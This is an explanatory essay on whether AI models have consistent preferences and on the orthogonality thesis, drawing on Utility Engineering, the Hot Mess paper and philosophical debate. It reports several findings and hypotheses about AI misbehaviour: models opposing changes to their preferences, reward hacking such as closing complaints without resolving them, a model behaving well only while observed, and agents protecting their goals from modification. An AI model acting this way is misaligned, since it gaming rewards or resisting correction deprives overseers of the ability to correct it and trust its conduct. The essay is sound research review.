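Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 1, a gift of $10 has a mean utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5. Then the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match a model's answers. If these also predict choices that weren't used in the search, the model's preferences are fairly consistent. If a model had many circular preferences, the means and variances would predict its choices badly.

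The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, and the largest had them in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. A model that chose at random within each pair would have them in 25%, since two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are circular.

Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as a candidate's chance of winning an election.

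The researchers then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. So the utilities also predict open-ended answers, not just choices between lettered options, though the questions were hypothetical.

More capable models also had more similar utilities. This could be because intelligence leads minds towards the same values, or because the models learned from much the same text. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the shared text is the cause.

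One of their results fits less well with the idea that models grow more consistent as they become more capable. They offered models $1,000 now or another sum up to five years later. The more capable the model, the better a hyperbolic curve described how it discounted later payments. People tend to discount this way too, and it makes them change their minds. Suppose an agent divides the value of each payment by 1 + t, where t is the delay in months. It values $1,500 in a month at $750, so it prefers $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, it values the $1,500 at about $107 and the $1,000 at about $77, so it plans to wait for the larger payment, but when the year is over it will take the $1,000.

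### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Some of the fitted values were disturbing. The researchers asked models to compare saving various numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for each country. If ten lives from one country have the same utility as one life from another, the exchange rate between them is ten to one. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

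More capable models were more opposed to having their preferences changed in the future, but they were also more opposed to AIs gaining power by force.

The logarithm makes the exchange rates sensitive to small changes. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a gap of 1.15 between their values of b produces a rate of ten to one, and half that gap produces about three to one. A change in wording could therefore greatly alter the rate without changing which country comes first.

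A critic found roughly this after rerunning some of the tests with the published code. The original question didn't say what would happen to the people in the option not chosen, so a model could read it as asking which of two pieces of news was better rather than whom to save. When the critic specified that those people would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions.

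The critic also questioned the evidence that models are selfish. GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when "you" was described as an AI assistant, so it may not always have taken "you" to mean an AI.

The paper's lead author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. The author also pointed to checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, several phrasings, different labels for the options, and long stretches of unrelated code. But the author accepted that the models have no single utility function and reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to one to one when models could reason before answering.

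We shouldn't conclude that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person, because nobody put it in a situation where it could, and its preference weakened when it reasoned or when the question was clearer. The rankings may still reflect a real bias. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* reports on later tests with a similar method, in which only one model valued lives roughly equally across race and sex.

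The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. Even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes chose the same letter after the two options were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It always chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and always chose the car when they lowered it to $1,000.

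That is good evidence of near-indifference in this case. But the researchers average over both orders, which turns contradictory answers into a 50–50 preference before they test for consistency. Someone who asks a model for a decision usually asks once, with the options in one order, and gets whichever answer that order favours.

### Consistent choices, changeable strength

Economists have more recently tested models with methods they developed to study people's choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments. For example, one investment might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, and another an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

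The models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first. Before a language model produces a letter, it computes a score for each possible one, and the gap between two scores determines how likely it is to choose each. With two options and the usual randomness setting, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is A's score minus B's. Buchanan and Foster could read these scores directly in models whose internal workings are public. For the others, they estimated them from repeated choices.

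The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive. They avoided investments that were worse in every respect and responded smoothly to gradual changes in risk and return. But moving an option within the list could change its score. Adding an obviously bad third investment could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other.

These effects usually didn't change the order of preference. Suppose the gap is 1, so the model chooses A 73% of the time. If an irrelevant change lowers the gap by 0.4, the model still chooses A 65% of the time. But if the gap had been only 0.2, the same change would have lowered the probability of choosing A from 55% to 45%, and the model would now favour B. A model can therefore look very consistent on easy choices and still be quite easy to sway on close ones.

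All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees, and the researchers could give a model almost any attitude to risk by training it further. A consistent preference might therefore just reflect how developers happened to train the model.

Other tests of this kind have had mixed results. Some use a rule that economists apply to shoppers. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and you spend $12 on 2 apples and 5 pears. The next day the prices are swapped, and you spend $12 on 5 apples and 2 pears. Each time, you could have bought the other basket for $9, so no fixed set of tastes explains both purchases. On one common index you score 0.75, because the other basket cost 75% of what you spent. Perfectly consistent choices score 1.

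*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on this index, better than people in similar experiments. However, they offered it only two goods at a time and a limited number of budgets, which left it few chances to be inconsistent. The paper also reports that in 2026 Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the four axioms of expected utility theory, though fewer when models reasoned for longer.

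### Two ways of being wrong

A model can have consistent preferences and still fail to get what it prefers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a very capable AI that went wrong would steadily pursue the wrong goal or behave like a "hot mess", taking actions that don't serve any goal.

A clock that is always ten minutes fast has a bias. A clock that is right on average but wanders by ten minutes in either direction has a high variance. To separate the two in language models, the researchers had models attempt each question at least 30 times. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its attempts scatter around that average. For suitable measures of error,

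error = bias² + variance

The share of error that comes from variance is

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

where the totals run over all the questions. A model that makes exactly the same mistakes every time scores 0, and a model whose answers are right on average but scattered scores 1.

This share can rise while a model improves, as in an invented example:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
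|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10% |
| **Large model** | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |

The large model makes less than half as much error as the small one. Most of its remaining error is inconsistent because most of its bias is gone. Error-incoherence could rise even if variance fell, as long as squared bias fell faster.

When a single check can only be passed or failed, a model's error-incoherence on it always equals its pass rate. Hägele and colleagues scored coding tasks this way, marking each check of a model's program as a pass or a fail. If a model passes a check in 70% of attempts, its total error on that check is 0.3, its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09, and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so its error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.3 = 70%. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 90% of the time therefore becomes far more "incoherent" by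 this measure, although most people would call it more reliable.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence generally rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning comes with less consistent errors. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistent errors, because a model that is already unsure may reason for longer.

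Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models had lower total error on both sets of questions, but on the hardest ones, squared bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

Hägele and colleagues found something similar when they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but a larger share of their remaining error was variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right target faster than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably.

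Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model tested except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the finding about longer attempts, because a larger reasoning limit gives a model more opportunity to correct itself, while an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is having difficulty.

Averaging several attempts helped much more. It divides the variance by the number of attempts without changing the bias. For the large model in the example, averaging three attempts would reduce the variance from 0.03 to 0.01, the total error to 0.02 and error-incoherence to 50%. But this works only when someone can collect several answers before acting on any of them, so it can't help after an AI agent has already done something harmful, such as deleting a company's database.

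The paper also includes a survey of 15 people that one of the researchers ran in 2023. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and the other six by how well their behaviour fitted a single, consistent set of goals. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for consistency. This is evidence about how people see intelligent agents, but hardly any about how those agents work. For example, a bacterium may seem more consistent than a corporation just because it can do fewer things.

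### Can mistakes reveal a model's goals?

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion drew more criticism than their measurements did.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error due to variance, tells us little about whether the model is dangerous. A model could have high error-incoherence but almost no error, and such a model would be extremely good at achieving its goals. The post also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

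A model can pursue the same goal consistently and still get inconsistent results. For example, a model that solves a coding task in half its attempts may be trying to solve it every time, even if its approach varies.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that high variance would still be good news about a model that went wrong. Any unintended goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time, so the copies would be less likely to work together towards it. He agreed that the effect of size is complex, but said that the effect of task length is very robust. He also expects smarter models to get better at pursuing the outcomes they were trained to achieve, so the dispute is about the failures that remain.

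According to Sohl-Dickstein, if a model secretly pursued its own goal, its errors would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true if it pursues the goal during the tests. But as the critical post pointed out, such a model might behave well while researchers were watching, in which case they could learn nothing about its plans from its measured errors.

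The paper itself describes how a capable model could also consistently pursue a bad goal because its developers rewarded the wrong thing. A company that rewards a model for every customer complaint it closes may get one that reliably closes complaints without resolving them. As models became more capable, their other errors would shrink, and this one would make up most of what was left. Hägele and colleagues say their tasks didn't have this problem to any meaningful extent, so their experiments couldn't measure it.

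Two other posts dispute what the measure captures. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models being tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. One member of the research team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they studied, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

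### Why both findings can be true

*Utility Engineering* measures which outcomes a model says it prefers, using questions that have no correct answer and that the model answers with one letter. *The Hot Mess of AI* mostly measures mistakes on tasks that do have a correct answer, often after long reasoning or many actions. A language model could have consistent preferences and still perform inconsistently on tasks, just as a chess player can want to win every game and blunder in a different way each time.

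The two methods also treat randomness in opposite ways. Mazeika and colleagues pool repeated answers to find the preference behind them, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. Taking the majority answer from ten tries at the same question makes a model's choices look more like those of an agent with stable preferences, but when one copy works alone for hours, the result depends on a single attempt.

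## Can high intelligence be combined with any goal?

Nothing in logic or in what we know about computing seems to prevent a superintelligent agent from having almost any final goal. But some goals may be more likely than others in the systems engineers actually build. Much of the disagreement comes from treating an argument that such agents are possible as an argument that intelligence and goals are not linked at all.

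### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. He pictured intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. On this view, a superintelligence could want only to calculate the digits of pi, count the grains of sand on Boracay, or make as many paperclips as possible.

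Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, and a search for the best plan works the same way whatever the goal. Someone who knows a lot about steel and shipping can use that knowledge to make paperclips or build hospitals.

Bostrom thinks the idea that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal is hard to accept because the only highly intelligent minds we know are human. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different from each other, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. An intelligent alien would probably care about things like food, injury and its offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

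The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis resembles Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn which acts are good and still have no motive to do them. But Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, an agent could have a stronger desire that outweighs them, or be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Engineers might also build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

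### Armstrong's argument

The fullest defence of the thesis is *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, so he sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

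Armstrong first considers agents that could exist in theory. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, chooses whatever actions will bring it the most reward, and it works with any reward signal. Anyone who can measure progress towards a goal can use that measure as the reward. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent with vast resources and some goal G, which sets out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G as well as possible. That machine would be a highly intelligent agent with goal G. If no such machine is possible, the agent designing it must fail, and so must a human society that badly wants to build one, even with a million years and enormous resources.

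Armstrong next asks which goals engineers could give an AI of roughly human intelligence. If they can build one at all, they can presumably give it any goal that some human has had, and humans have included both saints and serial killers. To extend the range, he points out that people will do almost anything at gunpoint, following orders only as a means to their final goal of survival. An engineer could combine the gunman and the victim in one program. A simple part would measure progress towards a goal G and threaten to erase a cleverer part whose final goal was to survive. The program as a whole would then pursue G.

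The last step concerns superhuman AI, where Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable. The process that produces a superintelligence might favour certain goals. His opponents might say that every superintelligence humans could design would end up with one of a few goals, whatever its designers wanted. Armstrong replies that designers who suspected this would do everything they could to prevent it, and so would an AI that was improving itself. If they failed, we should expect accidents to produce a wider variety of goals.

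He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each option would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis has to deny that such an oracle is possible.

The oracle argument is the most persuasive because it assumes little. Every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if only agents with certain goals could use this skill. The argument from human variety is weaker because its examples, from saints to serial killers, all have roughly human intelligence. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines we could build but don't prove it. He thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning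 that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

### Why an agent would normally keep its goal

An agent that started with a bad goal might drop it once it was intelligent enough to see that it was bad. But Omohundro and Bostrom expect that an intelligent agent will usually protect its final goal from change.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström explains why an intelligent agent might keep its goal, using the example of a paperclip maximiser that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better one. Suppose it expects to make 10 million paperclips if it keeps its goal and 1,000 if it switches. It hasn't switched yet, so it judges both goals by the number of paperclips it would make, and switching looks much worse. The agent could understand every argument for preserving ecosystems and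 still see no reason to change.

An agent that can modify itself might escape its designers' control by changing its goal to something easier. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the ability to self-modify is harmless in this respect if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that meets both conditions could still have a bad goal.

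In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she stops. She worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second, so she never neglected a goal she had at the time.

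A critic answered, in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and pressing the button is a necessary means to it. Another participant distinguished two kinds of agent by what they maximise:

Σ V₀(s_t)  or  Σ V_t(s_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is the value the agent assigns to that state by its present standards, and V_t is the value it will assign by its standards at time t. An agent that maximises the first sum will protect its present values, while one that maximises the second would like to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy.

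The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue, rather than wanting to satisfy whatever goals she has each day. A co-author of the paper accepted in the discussion that AIs may well preserve their goals for other reasons, for example because they were built to care about things as people do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what rationality alone requires, and less about what a paperclip maximiser would do.

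There are exceptions, though. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Häggström adds that the threat works if the maximiser follows causal or evidential decision theory, but apparently not if it follows functional decision theory, which is partly meant to protect agents from this kind of blackmail.

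In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe other cases in which an AI would rewrite its goals. Like Omohundro, they expect a somewhat irrational AI to make itself more rational. An AI that can modify itself should therefore usually improve its methods and leave its final goal unchanged.

Bostrom lists some less dramatic exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal. Even a selfish agent can therefore have a reason to become more trustworthy, but only if others can see its goals. An agent might also delete part of its goal if that part would hardly ever matter and took up a lot of storage. Or it might have wanted from the start to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

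### Wouldn't a superintelligence question its goal?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. This is plausible if intelligence means general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more. Its second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. This is plausible if intelligence means only instrumental intelligence, skill at reaching a given goal. If the word means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

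They argue that general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Similarly, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep asking which battles are worth fighting.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a superintelligent program that plays Go. According to those who warn of catastrophe, it could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it would apparently never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its thinking arbitrary. They ask why a program that can think about the whole world in order to win can't also think about whether winning is worthwhile.

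Häggström answers that high intelligence can be combined with any goal. A highly intelligent program whose goal is to win at Go could consider every thought that humans can without accepting all of them. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. Likewise, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that it is better to keep promises, other things being equal, is false, and the program will reject it because it is intelligent.

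Häggström also denies that there are two kinds of intelligence. When the paperclip maximiser considers its captor's ultimatum, it thinks about its own goals and even changes them, but it does all this to get more paperclips. He says he would struggle to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He compares the maximiser to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose, though he may be perfectly able to think about other ways to live.

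This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. However broadly an agent thinks, it can still use the results for a narrow purpose, like a general who reconsiders everything about the war except whether to win it. But the reply assumes that "better" can only mean better by the agent's own goal, which is part of the dispute. Häggström admits that his defence is somewhat circular, and that it fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both discover and obey.

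He also describes a possibility between the extremes, which Armstrong suggested to him. If an agent's goals change over time, they may eventually settle, and they might be able to do so almost anywhere, only on the one true morality, or on any of a limited number of goals. In the intermediate case, where the number is limited, designers couldn't give a superintelligence any goal they liked, but they could try to start it close enough to a good one that it would end up there.

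Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, and they warn that highly capable systems with this kind of intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use them badly.

### People change their goals

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. If the argument for goal preservation were right about all intelligent agents, it seems this shouldn't happen.

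Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what they are. But he accepts that people sometimes change the goals themselves. For example, a couple who don't especially like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. He points out that they may already have wanted to be parents, or to be people who care about someone in that way, so the change may serve a goal they had all along.

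In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung offers two further replies. One is that our final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This saves the argument, but it implausibly implies that someone who loses their faith and leaves a monastery after thirty years has not changed a final goal, because religion was never one.

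In his other, better reply, Dung suggests that intelligence and goals may be separate in AI systems even if they aren't in humans, because developers can set a system's goals by a process that doesn't involve its reasoning. Human reflection is therefore evidence that some intelligent minds revise their goals, but not that all of them must. It also doesn't show that reflection improves goals, since people have argued themselves into fanaticism as well as out of it.

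### Learning right and wrong along with everything else

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 2020 that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other. To understand the world, a mind has to notice which features of a situation matter and respond to them, and many of those features concern other people's feelings and interests. If the two kinds of learning develop together, sensitivity to moral considerations "could be a deep feature" of highly intelligent machines, and engineers couldn't easily remove it without damaging the machines' other abilities. Railton drew partly on studies of psychopaths, who seem to have mental deficits besides their moral ones.

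If Railton is right, most superintelligent systems would acquire moral abilities by default, and a bad one would be unlikely. But as Dung points out, Railton doesn't say that a superintelligence would have to be moral.

Dung replies that moral understanding differs from moral motivation, so a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics without caring about it. Similarly, a con artist has to be very sensitive to other people's feelings, but uses that sensitivity to rob them.

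The reply works against anyone who infers good conduct from good moral reasoning. It is weaker if Railton means that a mind learns about other people partly by caring about them. A child who is upset when a friend cries may learn things about people that an indifferent child misses. If so, motivation would be part of how the ability develops. But that would describe how human children learn, and a language model can learn what makes people cry from millions of descriptions.

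*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is never separate from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It concludes that stories about paperclip maximisers are highly unrealistic. The premise is reasonable, but it shows only that evolved minds have some values, which is as true of crocodiles as of humans. An AI didn't evolve by having to find food, so even this link between intelligence and values may not hold for it.

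### From possible to likely

Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments mostly show that a superintelligence with a terrible goal is possible. Some critics complain that writers on AI risk treat this as though it showed that such a machine is likely. Something can be possible but very unlikely, such as a shuffled pack of cards coming out in perfect order.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend the modest claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives, but then reason as if the two were almost unrelated in practice. A commenter on *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* argues that the modest claim is too weak to help much in estimating risk, since it is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1.

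As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the modest claim, training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Even this is enough to refute the argument that we needn't worry about an AI's goals because it will be too intelligent to have bad ones.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky defends a stronger version, in which a goal makes an intelligent agent harder to create only to the extent that the goal itself is hard to pursue. He imagines an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no particular trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could presumably use the same reasoning.

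The example shows that an ordinary mind can pursue paperclips, but not that a desire for paperclips for their own sake is as easy to produce as any other desire. The people making paperclips for the alien would still want what people usually want, and would stop when the alien stopped paying them.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), rejects what he calls the practically relevant version of the orthogonality thesis. He accepts that there could be a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from goals to that degree. He proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead of one that puts the two at a right angle.

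Aaronson's main reason is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. He credits it with widening our sympathies and helping to end slavery. He argues that if learning makes people better, we can't also believe that what a mind knows has no effect on what it wants. He also describes the Second World War as a civilisation-scale test of the thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted more of the best scientists.

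The war is weak evidence because many of those scientists had fled the persecution of Jews by Germany and its allies, so they didn't have to be better people than their colleagues to end up on the other side. Armstrong's own list of scientists who behaved badly includes Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics who became a prominent Nazi. The argument from education is better, but the people who learned from their education already had sympathies it could widen. A mind that began with no concern for anyone might learn the same history only as useful facts about how people behave.

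Aaronson also doubts that future AIs will single-mindedly pursue one goal. He asks whether ChatGPT's goal is to be helpful and inoffensive, to predict the next word, both, or neither. The argument that an AI will protect its goals depends on it having a definite goal, so the argument becomes less clear if the AI's goals are partial or changeable.

### At an angle

Jessica Taylor, who formerly worked on the theory of AI alignment, rejects the strong version for different reasons in *The obliqueness thesis* (2024). She thinks the relationship between intelligence and values is oblique, meaning that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't make all agents agree. This falls between an orthogonal relationship, in which intelligence has basically no effect on values, and what she calls a diagonal one, in which values converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

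Taylor also argues that an agent that learns a lot may have to change its goal slightly to keep having a goal at all, because the concepts it used to state the goal may not fit its new understanding of the world. A paperclip is a natural thing to care about if you think of the world as containing desks and sheets of paper. An agent with a much better theory of physics may think in terms that have no obvious place for paperclips, and would have to decide whether a clip made of a few thousand atoms counts. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating old goals into new concepts.

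People who think hard about their values often notice that they treat similar cases differently, and change their values to be more consistent. For example, someone might believe that their identity depends on which atoms make up their body, then give this up on realising that exact replacements would make no difference. Taylor expects more intelligent agents to notice more of these similarities and change their values accordingly.

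A third argument is that we can't cleanly separate beliefs from values. Suppose one shopkeeper thinks there is a 1% chance of a flood and that a flood would be as bad as losing $100,000. Another thinks the chance is 2% but that a flood would be only half as bad. Each has an expected loss of $1,000, so both would pay up to that amount for full insurance. Someone who saw only their choices couldn't tell whether they differed in their beliefs or their values. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too. She rightly considers this one of her weaker arguments, since beliefs and values can be distinct inside an agent even when an observer has trouble telling them apart.

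Taylor very tentatively guesses that the relationship is only three degrees from diagonal, but says it is unclear what question this answers. She doesn't claim that superintelligent systems will be good. The AI researcher Wei Dai replied that unless all superintelligent systems end up with the same values, giving them the right ones is as important as ever.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that among AIs that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to outlast the others, so the eventual winners will care about neither paperclips nor human morality. But a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would also gather knowledge and keep its options open, because that is how to get the most paperclips. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same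 intermediate ones, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Competition would then favour this behaviour without strongly favouring any particular final goal.

### What training makes likely

Bostrom wrote that we could often predict an AI's goals from what its designers wanted, if the designers were competent, and that a digital copy of a human brain might keep human motives. But he thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi than one whose goal was to promote human welfare.

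This was a natural guess in 2012, when people pictured programmers writing the goal into the code. A line of code can define the digits of pi but not human welfare. Nobody writes a final goal into a language model this way. The model gets much of its ability by learning to predict human text, in which people constantly express human concerns and hardly anyone cares only about making paperclips. A developer who wanted a paperclip maximiser would have to train those concerns out of the model, or at least train it to ignore them. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models have more similar preferences, which is consistent with this account because the models learned from much the same text.

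*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) goes further and treats language models' good answers to dilemmas from science fiction as evidence against the orthogonality thesis. But those answers are at most evidence about one way of building AI, while the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Human text also contains plenty of cruelty and greed, so a model that learned human concerns from it wouldn't necessarily learn the good ones.

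Dung argues that reinforcement learning, another part of modern training, supports the thesis. Developers choose a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the system learns to get higher scores. The same method can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, as long as it receives rewards often enough to learn from them. For instance, developers could reward a chess program for losing, and it would become very good at losing.

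Systems often learn to maximise a badly chosen reward as competently as a well-chosen one. Dung cites game-playing programs that found ways to collect points without playing as intended, such as by going round in circles forever. Becoming more skilled didn't lead these programs to do what their designers wanted, because the designers had rewarded something else.

The argument assumes that we can identify a system's goal from its reward function. Dung defines a goal modestly, as a pattern in behaviour, which makes this assumption reasonable for a program that circles to score points. But a system could also learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward during training. Its goals would then be harder to predict, and this would give us no reason to expect good ones.

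Dung admits that the argument may not extend to very broad abilities. A program can master one game by maximising almost any score, but it is unclear whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce a system that solves complex real-world problems. If only a few kinds of reward can do that, systems with such broad abilities could have only a limited range of goals in practice. He adds that the argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways, whose final goals are harder to identify.

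Language models may partly avoid this limit because their developers use more than one training method. If a model first gains broad abilities from human text, later rewards only have to redirect those abilities, not create them. Buchanan and Foster were able to give a model almost any attitude to investment risk by training it further, which suggests that developers can change at least some preferences after a model has become capable. But that attitude is a small part of what an agent might care about, so the result doesn't show that developers could replace everything a model has learned to value with the goal of making paperclips.

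## Would a smarter agent discover moral truths and act on them?

Some philosophers think a superintelligence would have to be moral, because it would work out what is right and then want to do it. Their argument depends on several controversial assumptions, and even if they are all true, it may prove less than it seems to. Attempts to derive morality from rationality alone have similar problems.

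### The argument for yes

Häggström set out the argument in 2018. In the version that Dung discusses, it has three premises:

1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. This is moral realism.
2. A superintelligence would know these truths, because they are knowable and it is extremely good at finding things out.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. This is moral internalism.

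It follows that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

Premise 3 is meant to rule out the objection that an agent could understand ethics perfectly and not care. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise.

The conclusion doesn't guarantee moral behavior, though, because a stronger desire can outweigh a moral motive, as Bostrom pointed out. A superintelligence with a slight wish to do right and a much stronger wish to make paperclips would still make paperclips.

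### Who accepts the premises?

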